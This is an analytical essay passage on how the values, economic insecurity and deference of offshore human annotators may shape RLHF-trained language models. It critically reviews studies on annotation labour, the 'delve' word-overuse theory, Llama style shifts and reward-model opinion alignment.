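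When at least one of the 21 principles favoured an answer and none opposed it, annotators still preferred the other answer 28.9% of the time in a dataset from Anthropic and 14.4% of the time in another, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators weren't working from these principles, and Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some of the pairs. The figures are better evidence that a list of sensible principles doesn't reproduce people's choices than that the annotators were careless.

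More detailed guidelines would only partly help. Buyl and colleagues explain that adding principles covers more cases but tends to create more conflicts, while making a principle more specific removes conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. OpenAI could have settled the question about the job abroad with a rule that a chatbot should respect an adult's independence. The annotator in Manila would then have had to choose A. But that rule is a value judgment, which its author would have made for every annotator and user. It also wouldn't cover a 17-year-old, and annotators might disagree about whether it still applied if the user's parents were ill and depended on her.

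The objection therefore holds for the many ratings that a rule settles, but not for the ones that matter most here. When the rules conflict or don't cover a case, annotators' own views can still decide the rating, unless a test item, a reviewer or a vote overrides them.

A developer could measure how much room its guidelines leave for annotators' values by giving the same contested comparisons to annotators in two countries, half of each group with the full guidelines and half with none. If the two countries differ by 20 percentage points without the guidelines and by 5 with them, the guidelines have removed three-quarters of the difference. In Davani and colleagues' experiment, a single definition narrowed the regional gaps. Pages of instructions and a chat room with researchers are much stronger controls, so a developer's full procedure would probably remove more of the difference.

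## Test whether economic insecurity biases judgments

An annotator who can't afford to lose the work feels more pressure from guidelines and reviewers. Critics of offshore annotation often say that precarity (insecure income and work) biases annotators' judgments, but they can mean three different things by this.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her employer hasn't paid her for overtime and asks what to do. Answer A tells her to demand the money in writing. Answer B warns that she could lose her job and suggests talking to her colleagues first. An annotator in Nairobi who is hurrying to meet a target may choose A because it appears first. This is noise, because haste or fatigue makes her choice a poorer record of what she thinks. She may also choose A out of deference, because she guesses that an American client wants the chatbot to tell people to stand up for their rights, and she fears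 having her work rejected. Or she may choose B because she has seen what happens to people who complain. This choice reflects her perspective, since insecurity has shaped what she sincerely believes about work.

Noise weakens her influence on the model. Deference transfers that influence to the client, or at least to the client she imagines. Perspective brings in a view that a more secure annotator might not hold, so it counts as a bias only if secure people's views are the standard. (Low pay also affects who takes the work to begin with, as *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people tagging misogynistic tweets, points out, but that is a separate effect.)

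### Noise: haste, fatigue and money worries

A simple model shows what noise does to the data. If a share e of a pool's choices are coin flips, and its members would otherwise choose answer A with probability p, then

reported share for A = (1 − e) × p + e/2

If 73% of annotators prefer A to B but a fifth of all choices are made at random, 68.4% of recorded choices will favor A. The reward model then scores A about 0.77 points above B, compared with about 1 point without the random choices. This kind of noise makes the annotators' preference look weaker but doesn't reverse it.

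Noise can still change whose values win if one pool has more of it. Suppose 70% of annotators in Ohio and 30% in Nairobi prefer A. With equal numbers from each place, the combined vote splits evenly. If half of the choices made in Nairobi are coin flips, 40% of the Nairobi choices favor A and the combined share rises to 55%. Ohio's preferred answer now wins, even though no annotator's preference has changed.

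The obvious test for noise is to vary pay and measure accuracy. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk put traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. Workers who were paid more per set sorted more sets, but no more accurately. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, found that pay affected the quality of questionnaire answers from Indian workers but not from American workers. Results from American workers may therefore not hold for offshore annotators.

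How pay is awarded may matter more than its level. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on tasks such as proofreading, where extra effort finds more errors, but not on some others. They also concluded that all pay on Mechanical Turk is partly conditional on performance, because workers believe a client may reject poor work. Fear of rejection may therefore reduce noise on tasks that have a right answer, but encourage deference on the overtime question, which has none.

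Higher pay also can't fix a schedule that leaves too little time to think. Wang and colleagues report that Indian annotators usually worked eight to ten hours a day and sometimes twelve, on contracts that lasted 12 to 18 months on average. When a team met its daily target, the firm commonly raised it. Some firms skipped the training for a new project to impress a client with their speed. Platform workers also lose time to unpaid chores such as searching for tasks. These chores took up about a third of their working time in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021). These conditions seem likely to cause errors, though the studies didn't measure how many.

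Some researchers believe that worrying about money makes people think less well even when they have enough time. In the best-known study, *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India before and after harvest. The farmers receive most of their income at harvest, so each was poor before it and much better off afterwards. After the harvest, they solved about 25% more reasoning puzzles, and they were quicker and made fewer mistakes on a test of attention. The researchers argued that money worries use up mental capacity that people need for other things.

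A similar comparison in the United States found no such effect. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income Americans to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday had less cash but did just as well on the cognitive tests and were no more or less willing to take risks. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since a payday is a much smaller event than a harvest. But the American study assigned people at random, whereas many things besides money change in a village at harvest time.

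Later work mostly suggests that the effect is smaller. *Does Alleviating Poverty Increase Cognitive Performance?* (Szaszi, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial that gave $200, about three months' income, to randomly chosen poor men in Liberia. After a few weeks, the gain in cognitive performance was about a third of what earlier, non-randomised research had suggested, and after a year it was about a quarter. The researchers could not tell whether there was any real effect. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, many of which did not test thinking ability, and reported that some clearly replicated while others clearly failed to.

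Uncertainty may do more harm than a low income, which matters for annotators, who often don't know whether they will have work next month. *Cognitive Droughts* (Lichand and Mani, 2020) found that the risk of poor rainfall worsened Brazilian farmers' attention, memory and self-control, but offering them drought insurance didn't help.

*Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to annotation. The participants were low-income workers in an Indian workshop who made disposable leaf plates and earned a fixed amount per plate. The researchers gave some of them part of their wages early, without changing the rate. These workers quickly paid off debts and bought household essentials. Their output then rose by about 7%, and they made fewer careless mistakes. The gains were concentrated among the poorest.

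This is good evidence that money worries can cause errors at work, since only the timing of the wages differed. But a 7% change in output is modest, and stitching leaves is not much like comparing two answers about unpaid overtime. If the effect on annotation is about as large, it would make the ratings slightly noisier but would hardly explain a consistent preference for one kind of answer.

### Deference: guessing what the client wants

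Deference threatens the values that enter training more than random answers do, because it pushes many annotators in the same direction. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence. Miceli and Posada studied a Buenos Aires outsourcing firm they call Alamo and three annotation platforms used by Venezuelans. They collected 210 sets of instructions and conducted 55 interviews, 41 of them with annotators.

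Some of the instructions contained threats. One set included a statement that the client valued workers' "individual opinion" and a warning that anyone giving low-quality answers would be "banned and not paid". A worker who takes both statements seriously has to find out which opinions count as low quality.

A ban can also cost a worker money she has already earned. The platforms paid out only after a balance reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and workers banned before then lost their balance. Workers earned about $20 a week on average, so a ban just short of a $12 minimum would take more than half a week's income. One annotator with diabetes, who paid for her own insulin, said the platform was her only income. Another said a platform would expel people who had followed its instructions thoroughly if the client thought the result was wrong.

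Gonzalo, a Venezuelan annotator, gave Miceli and Posada the clearest example of a worker's own view differing from the client's. He labelled hateful posts, and the examples in the instructions were much simpler than the posts he saw. He said that a Latino would consider a sentence like "kick the latinos out" hateful, but the client would not and would mark his work wrong if he labelled it that way. If he gives the answer he expects the client to want, the dataset will record that a Latin American found the sentence acceptable.

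Workers also help each other guess what clients want. Members of online groups write guides in Spanish to help colleagues understand tasks and avoid bans, including one for labelling hate speech. This is sensible, since most of those interviewed knew little English, but it means that their guesses are not independent. Many errors cancel out when annotators misjudge what the client wants in different ways, but if they all follow the same guide, its author's idea of the client can shape the whole dataset.

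Miceli and Posada found the Venezuelan workers through online worker groups and personal introductions, so people with grievances may be over-represented. Alamo also appears to be the same firm that Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed in 2019, so the two studies may not be independent evidence about Argentina. Interviews can show that deference happens, but not how often.

Annotators also defer to clients for reasons other than insecurity. Alamo's annotators had regular salaries and were satisfied with their jobs, yet most said they would follow the client's opinion when unsure, because the client knew what the system was for and how it would make money. That sounds more like respect for the client's knowledge than fear, though Alamo deliberately hires people from slums who would struggle to find another office job.

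Even people with little to lose give some weight to what they think others want from them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told participants in classic economics experiments, mostly online workers, which result the researchers expected. Groups that heard opposite expectations differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers instead said that participants would be doing them a favour by acting in a certain way, the difference was several times larger. A client who can ban workers presumably has more influence than a researcher asking for a favour.

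### What "The Consensus Trap" establishes

In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make the strongest general claim about deference. They use the term "performative alignment" to describe insecure workers putting compliance ahead of their honest opinions to avoid losing pay. They say the threat of non-payment forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural truths and guess what the client wants.

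The review of 346 papers cites only three of them for this claim. One, by Miceli and Posada, supports it well for Venezuela but less well for Argentina. Another, by Wang and colleagues, studied Indian annotators who mostly labelled images for self-driving cars and so had few cultural views to suppress. Their accounts are better evidence of pressure to obey than of hidden opinions.

The third is *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* by Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues (2022), which is about low-income women doing online piecework in India. Munir and colleagues also cite it for the point that some women annotate in secret because of their families' expectations, so the pressure comes from the household rather than the client.

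Two of the three studies also share an author, Posada or Wang, with the review. The review therefore adds less independent confirmation than its size suggests, though the overlap isn't improper, since both are experts in the field.

A related claim in the review, that workers have an economic incentive to give quick and generic answers, also has mixed support. One source cited for it, *History for Visual Dialog* (Agarwal, Bui and colleagues, 2020), examined online workers' conversations about pictures and found that few of their questions depended on anything said earlier. That fits the claim, but the way the researchers set up the conversations could explain the result just as well as pay could.

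There is therefore good evidence that some economically insecure annotators hide their views, but none of these studies shows that most do, or how much this changes their ratings.

### How deference hides a difference

A formula shows why the size of the effect matters:

reported rating = (1 − d) × own view + d × expected client view

Here d is how strongly an annotator defers to the client. It ranges from 0 for someone who always gives her own view to 1 for someone who always gives the client's. For a whole pool, d can also be the share of choices in which annotators defer completely.

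Suppose that 70% of annotators in Ohio and 50% in Nairobi sincerely prefer answer A to the overtime question, and that both groups believe the client would choose A 80% of the time. If d is 0.6 for everyone, the share of annotators who report A is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 80 = 76% in Ohio and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68% in Nairobi. The reported gap is 8 percentage points, while the true gap is 20.

| Strength of deference (d) | Ohio reports A | Nairobi reports A | Visible gap |
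|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both places | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 0.6 in both places | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| 0.2 in Ohio, 0.6 in Nairobi | 72% | 68% | 4 points |

The smaller gap is also much harder to detect. If each person makes one choice, researchers would need about 100 annotators in each city for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, and about 500 for the 8-point gap. A developer that ran the smaller study could easily conclude that nationality makes no difference.

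Deference can also make groups with the same preferences look different. If 50% of both groups sincerely prefer A, but d is 0.2 in Ohio and 0.6 in Nairobi, the reported shares are 56% and 68%. The Kenyans would seem to favor demanding the money in writing more than the Americans do, when the only difference is that they are more worried about their jobs.

The formula assumes that annotators have some idea of what the client wants. Often they have very little, especially on moral questions the instructions don't mention. An annotator who wants to please the client but can't guess its view may choose at random, which produces noise, or use her own opinion. Deference is probably strongest where the client corrects annotators' work often enough for them to learn its preferences.

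Nobody knows a typical value of d for annotators who work on chatbots. It is unlikely to be close to 1 everywhere, because paid participants from different regions rated comments differently in the D3CODE experiment. But those participants risked little by giving an unusual rating. An annotator whose rent depends on one client has more reason to be careful, so such experiments may overstate how much of a national difference remains in commercial annotation.

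### Perspective: what insecurity teaches people

There is fairly good evidence that economic insecurity changes people's political and moral views. Margalit (2013), in *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, followed a national sample of Americans for four years around the 2008 financial crisis. People who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, Republicans more so than Democrats. He surveyed the same people before and after, so the change can't be explained by those who lost jobs having always held different views. But it mostly faded when their situation improved.

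Security also seems to affect beliefs among people who are all poor. In *The Formation of Beliefs*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007) studied families who had occupied land on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. The government tried to buy out the original owners and give the families legal titles, but some owners fought this in court. Whether a family received a title therefore depended on who had owned its plot, not on the family itself. Years later, those with titles scored 20% higher than those without on an index of pro-market beliefs, such as the belief that a person can succeed without the support of a large group. The beliefs of those with titles were about as favourable to the market as those of Buenos Aires residents in general.

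Long-term economic decline may also affect attitudes to authority. In *The Economic Origins of Authoritarian Values* (2021), Ballard-Rosa, Malik and colleagues found that people in parts of Britain where Chinese imports had done more damage to local industry held more authoritarian values. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from land titles because the regions differ in other ways.

These studies measured opinions about society, not ratings of text. The closest experiment to a rating task is an older one, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993), which asked richer and poorer people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Poorer participants were more likely to call such acts morally wrong, and class made more difference than which city people lived in.

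That result is hard to apply to annotators because the richer participants in the experiment were also better educated, while many offshore annotators combine a degree with a low and uncertain income. They might judge the flag like other graduates and the overtime question like other insecure workers. They may also be well off compared with their neighbours. When the Venezuelans were earning about $20 a week, they told Miceli and Posada that the national minimum wage was around $1 a month.

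Economic insecurity is most likely to matter when a prompt concerns work, debt, rent, public benefits or how to deal with someone in power. Users ask about these things without political or moral language, so the share of InstructGPT prompts that asked for a moral judgment, roughly 1%, may understate how often such questions come up. There is much less reason to expect secure and insecure annotators from the same country to differ on questions about euthanasia or blasphemy.

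### Do people in weak positions notice more?

Some philosophers see an advantage in these differences. According to the standpoint argument, from feminist philosophy of science, people with little power can notice things that others miss. A domestic worker, for instance, has to understand how both her employer's household and her own think, while her employer can manage without knowing much about her.

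González Barman and colleagues apply the argument cautiously to RLHF. They write that marginalised people "may sometimes" be able to combine the views of insiders and outsiders, and ask whether developers should go beyond proportional representation. They suggest trying pools that slightly over-represent marginalised groups and seeing how much the model's answers change. They discuss gender, ethnicity and social class but not insecure work, so applying their argument to annotators' contracts extends it.

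That extension is plausible for at least some tasks. Miceli and Posada describe instructions for labelling street images that covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but not people lying there, until the client added a label for them. Someone who rarely sees people sleeping in the street could more easily make that omission, while an annotator who passes them on her way to work would probably have noticed it at once.

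Insecure work is normal in most of the world. The International Labour Organization estimates that nearly 60% of workers, about two billion people, are in informal employment, which usually lacks a contract or social protection. If 60% of the world's workers are insecure but only 20% of a developer's American annotators are, the dissimilarity index between the two groups is 0.40. An offshore pool in which everyone is insecure also scores 0.40, because it differs by the same amount in the other direction. An equal mixture of the American and offshore pools scores 0, so on this one trait, adding offshore annotators corrects the American pool's skew.

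Both arguments depend on insecure workers saying what they think. In the formula above, deference moves a rating by d times the gap between the annotator's own view and the one she expects the client to hold. If d is 0.6 and the expected client view is 80% for A, a group in which 70% sincerely choose A moves by 6 points, while a group in which 20% do moves by 36. Deference therefore has the largest effect on the views furthest from the client's, which are the views that matter to the standpoint argument.

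Deference affects representation just as seriously. Suppose that the Ohio annotators don't defer at all and report 70% for A, while d is 0.6 in Nairobi. If everyone were sincere, adding an equal number of Nairobi annotators would lower the combined share from 70% to 60%. With deference, Nairobi reports 68% and the combined share falls only to 69%. A demographic table would show a pool that was half Kenyan and half insecure, but the combined share would fall only a tenth as far as it would if everyone were sincere.

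Alamo, which has a policy of hiring from the slums, is an example of the problem. Its workers have the kind of experience that a supporter of the standpoint argument would look for. But before a project starts, the team holds a "criteria alignment" meeting, which one of the firm's quality analysts said was meant to ensure that "we all think in the same way". On the platforms, workers had no way to tell clients that a category was missing.

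Social position may give people an insight, but they also need a safe way to express it. The women who changed primatology, the example that González Barman and colleagues use, could publish what they had seen and argue for it under their own names. An annotator who notices something that the client has missed may only be able to record it as an answer that a reviewer marks wrong.

The standpoint argument could still be right. If d is 0.2 rather than 0.6, four-fifths of the difference between groups remains. The case for including insecure workers therefore depends on d, which developers could measure but outsiders don't know.

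### An experiment that could separate the three effects

Comparing annotators in Nairobi with annotators in Ohio can't separate noise, deference and perspective, because the two groups differ in culture as well as economic security. A better experiment would vary the working conditions of people in the same place.

A researcher could recruit annotators in Nairobi on identical terms, then randomly assign them to one of four groups. Half would receive the usual pay and half substantially more. Within each half, some would have a guaranteed contract that no client could end because of an annotator's opinions, and the others would have the usual terms. Assignment should come after recruitment because advertising higher pay might attract different applicants. The researcher should only improve on existing conditions, to avoid making anyone less secure.

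Everyone would then judge the same items under the same guidelines. Some items should have clear right answers, some should be contested, like the overtime question, and a few should appear twice, several weeks apart. Afterwards, an independent team would ask each annotator which answer she prefers on every contested item and which she thinks the client would prefer. The supplier and the client must never see these replies, and the annotators must have good reason to believe that.

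| If insecurity causes... | Clear-cut and repeated items | Annotator's private view | Official ratings of contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | More errors and more self-contradiction | Much the same | Scattered around the private view |
| Deference | Much the same | Much the same | Closer to the expected client view |
| Perspective | Much the same | Different | Close to the private view |

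More than one effect may appear at once, and the private answers would help measure each. If 50% of a group privately prefer A, 80% expect the client to prefer it, and 68% choose it in their official ratings, then d = (68 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.6. The calculation works only on items where the private view and the expected client view differ. The researcher would also need to use the errors on the clear-cut items to correct for noise, which moves ratings toward 50%.

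The private answers are the weakest part of the design because an annotator who has learned to please clients may try to please researchers too. Asking the two questions in random order would help a little, and so would letting people answer through a workers' association they trust. The experiment would also detect noise and deference better than perspective. Someone who has been insecure for ten years won't see work differently after six weeks on a good contract. To study perspective, researchers would need longer studies of people whose security changed for reasons outside their control, like the families in Buenos Aires.

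Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Kaur and colleagues randomised when workers received their wages. Ho and colleagues varied whether online workers were guaranteed payment, though on a proofreading task with right answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested more than a dozen incentives on people answering questions about a website. Most had little effect, but accuracy improved when workers had to think about how others would answer and had money at stake. This shows that paid raters readily consider how they expect others to answer, which helps with factual questions but is a concern on contested ones.

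None of these studies combined random changes in pay and job security with contested items and a private record of each annotator's view. A company may have done so without publishing the result. A large supplier could run the experiment fairly cheaply, since it already controls the contracts and the items, but it would risk finding that its annotators' judgments partly reflect its clients' opinions.

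## Look for annotators' influence in the trained model

Annotators' judgments affect users only if those judgments change the model. Developers rarely publish the ratings, but anyone can search a model's answers for signs of the annotators' influence. The best traits to look for are common among the annotators, less common in the base model's training text, and easy to count. Word choice meets these criteria better than moral opinion does, because it can be measured in every answer, while few prompts call for a moral judgment.

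### The "delve" theory

In the spring of 2024, many people began to see the word "delve" as a sign that ChatGPT had written something. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024 in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research. When the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing, Nigerians objected online that their formal English has a somewhat different vocabulary.

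Alex Hern, a journalist at the Guardian, suggested that annotators in Nigeria, where AI companies buy annotation, may have taught ChatGPT their own formal English by voting for answers that sounded right to them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, called this "a pretty solid theory".

The theory holds only if many Nigerians rated answers for OpenAI, and there is little evidence that they did. Of the 18 InstructGPT annotators who gave a nationality, none was Nigerian and only one, a Zimbabwean, was African. Sama's workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI, which probably had little effect on the chatbot's writing style. OpenAI may have hired Nigerians later, but it has not published the nationalities of ChatGPT's annotators.

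Nigerians would also have to use "delve" more than other people do. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, including four forms of "delve", and looked for them in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most of the countries it covers. They found no variety of English in which these words were especially common. But a million words is a small sample for a word as rare as "delve", so they could easily have missed a real difference.

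### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) tested a broader version of the theory, that Nigerian annotators affect a model's whole style. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Remotasks cut off its Nigerian workers in March 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.1 that July. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, post-training should have pulled only Llama 2 towards Nigerian English.

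Chooi gave the same prompts to the base and post-trained versions of both models and counted every pair of neighbouring words in their output. The comparison texts were about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and about 7 million words of American English. Chooi compared the texts using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are a word pair's shares of all the pairs in the two texts, and the sums run over every pair. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no word pairs in common. For example, suppose we look only at whether writers choose "it is" or "it's". If "it is" makes up 80% of the cases in the Nigerian text, 40% in the American text and 70% in a model's answers, the model's distance is 0.10 from the Nigerian text and 0.26 from the American text.

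| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models were almost equally close to Nigerian English. Post-training moved both models away from Nigerian and American English alike. Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian text than from the American text, which increased the difference in favour of Nigerian English by 0.0033. For Llama 3.1, post-training reduced that difference by 0.0016. Chooi describes Llama 2 as moving towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 as moving away from it, but Llama 2 moved towards it only relative to American English.

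The word pairs suggest that much of the change was in formality. Post-training made "it is" and "is not" relatively more common in Llama 2, and both are more common in the Nigerian text. Llama 3.1 shifted towards "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi explains that most Nigerians learn English at school and that formal English is a sign of education in Nigeria. But Chooi also cites a survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing. Young annotators may write more like those students than like the writers in the Nigerian collection.

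It isn't certain that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, the parent of Remotasks, partly because Meta bought a large stake in it, but the purchase came two years after Llama 2. The closure also didn't necessarily remove Nigerians' judgments from Llama 3.1, since Meta could have kept using ratings it had already bought.

Chooi acknowledges that the two collections of text may also differ in more than nationality. Both base models were closer to the Nigerian text than to the American text, although they had learned from an internet dominated by American English. That would be strange if the distance mainly measured nationality, but less so if the Nigerian collection had more essays and reports and the American one had more fiction. The word pairs typical of the American text, such as "do you" and "and then", do look like storytelling. Post-training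 may therefore have made Llama 2's writing more like an essay rather than more like Nigerian English.

Meta changed other things between the two models, and by Llama 3 other AI models were generating most of its post-training data. Chooi also gives no margin of error for the distances, so another set of prompts might have produced shifts of a few thousandths in the other direction.

The counts for "delve" are too small to be conclusive. The word appeared in 5 of about 400,000 Nigerian word pairs and 22 of about 7 million American ones, making it four times as common in the Nigerian text. Post-training increased the number of pairs containing it from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. Adjusted for text length, the increase was eightfold for Llama 2 and sixfold for Llama 3.1, which fits the theory. But if the Llama 2 base model had produced one more pair containing the word, the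 eightfold increase would have been fourfold. After post-training, Llama 3.1 also used the word more than Llama 2 did, although it was supposed to have less Nigerian influence.

Chooi suggests a better test. Remotasks also closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines, so if annotators caused the shift, the same pattern should appear for Kenyan English but not for Philippine English. New Zealand English would provide another check because few annotators are likely to come from there. If Llama 2 also appears to have moved towards New Zealand English, Nigerian annotators probably don't explain the shift.

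### Do annotators prefer these words?

Researchers can also test the theory by asking people who resemble annotators to choose between texts. In a 2024 study, Juzek and Ward had 201 people in India compare two versions of the same scientific abstract, one of which contained several words that ChatGPT overuses. The 607 usable ratings showed no clear preference. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. They may have recognised it as one of ChatGPT's words. If so, the experiment came too late to show what annotators thought of "delve" before it became notorious.

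Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem. They had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 complete nearly 10,000 abstracts and identified words the post-trained version used more often. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and selected 30 pairs of similar length, with many of these words in one version and few in the other. They excluded any version containing "delve" or another notorious word, so the experiment tested how human feedback might encourage certain words in general, but not whether it encouraged "delve".

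The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. They excluded 187, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Such a small preference could still have a large effect on a chatbot. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives the favoured version a score about 0.1 higher. At the theoretical limit of training, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the chatbot producing that version would be about 2.6 times as high as before. With a strength of 0.02, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, they would be more than 100 times as high. Real training stops before that limit, but the calculation shows how a preference too slight for annotators to notice could become an obvious habit in the chatbot.

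The preference is less certain than the researchers suggest, though. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, but each of the 213 remaining participants rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for this, and it again gives 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The plausible range is therefore about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. (The very strong result they report for this regression comes from comparing 52.4% with zero instead of 50%.) The preference also varied with the words. When one version contained "nuanced", 46.6% of choices favoured the version with more of the overused words, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

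Even a clearer result would not show that nationality matters, because the study had no comparison group from elsewhere. Americans skimming the same abstracts might be just as likely to take "underscore" as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward say they can't tell whether the preference comes from participants' age, location, dialect or the task itself. Age is a plausible explanation, since nearly all the words chatbots overuse were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, and young people everywhere may like them.

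Adding an American group would help only if it were large. If Americans had no preference (50%) and the other group's true figure were 52.4%, researchers would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study therefore provides modest evidence that human feedback encourages certain words, but none that American annotators would have encouraged different ones.

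### Whose opinions do models share?

Researchers usually look for traces of annotators' opinions by giving models survey questions and comparing the answers with those of different groups. The best-known study of this kind, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), used nearly 1,500 questions from Pew surveys to compare nine models, all now obsolete, with 60 groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people.

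Santurkar and colleagues noted that this shift fitted what OpenAI had published about the InstructGPT annotators, most of whom were young and had degrees. This is only weak evidence of the annotators' influence, because OpenAI's own researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases, probably had a similar profile. Because all 60 groups were American, the study could also detect a shift toward American graduates but not toward Filipino ones.

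Reward models are a better place to look, since they learn directly from ratings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven publicly available ones. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and the scores were converted into percentages and compared with people's answers on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). On PRISM, a dataset of opinions and chatbot ratings from people in many countries, the models' match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The match varied more between models than between demographic groups.

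The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. On 493 questions from American surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. The models best matched people from the American South who had little formal education, which is nearly the opposite of the shift Santurkar and colleagues found.

Elle did not investigate who supplied the ratings used to train each model. Three of the seven models come from the same project, OpenAssistant, so some similarity among them is unsurprising. But another, Starling, was trained on rankings made by an AI model. If models trained on such different ratings favour the same groups, the raters are probably not the main reason.

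The method itself may be part of the reason. Suppose that 80% of graduates and 60% of people without a degree support some policy. A reward model that has learned no opinion and scores "support" and "oppose" equally would come out at 50%, which is closer to the people without a degree. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found that language models consistently seemed closest to whichever groups' answers were most evenly spread. This effect could partly explain both Elle's result and the base models' apparent closeness to Americans with lower incomes.

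### Training on one group's ratings

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by training copies of the same model on different groups' ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety, Inclusivity, and Model Behavior*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. The models the researchers trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently.

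This is better evidence than a match between a model's opinions and its annotators' profile, because the researchers chose whose ratings each copy learned from. It shows that differences between raters can affect a model. The way the ratings were combined also mattered, as keeping the raters' disagreements reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did.

The experiment doesn't show how much of an offshore workforce's outlook reaches a commercial model. None of the participants were in the countries that supply most offshore annotation, and none risked losing a job over an unusual rating. Each copy also learned from only one group's ratings, whereas a developer normally mixes everyone's, which dilutes each group's views.

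### The "Ghost Annotator"

One recent study seems to show that models' ratings are unusually far from those of African raters. For *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), Lai, Urbinati and colleagues had four small models from the Llama and Qwen families rate comments in four datasets, each covering one kind of harmful content, such as hate speech or violence. They scored each human rating by how far it departed from the model's prediction, then summarised each person by the three quartiles of their scores.

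The "ghost annotator" is a similar summary of the model, based on the comments where its rating differed from every human's. The researchers ranked people by how closely their summaries resembled the ghost annotator's, then calculated what share of each demographic group was in the closest quarter. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter.

Everyone in this comparison came from one dataset of ratings, D3CODE. When Lai and colleagues built the ghosts from the other three datasets, only 21 to 22% of sub-Saharan African men aged 18 to 30 were in the closest quarter, the lowest share of the ten groups compared. Women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania had the highest share, at 28 to 29%. The order at the top and bottom was the same for all four models, and they suggest that bias in the pre-training text is the cause.

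A 25% share of the 169 young sub-Saharan men would be about 42 people, and the actual figure was about 36 or 37. Chance alone would often produce a gap of five or six people, and one of the ten groups has to come last. The repeated results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they concern the same 169 men each time. When the researchers built the ghosts from D3CODE itself, these men came last for only two of the four models, and for Llama 3.1 they had the second-highest share.

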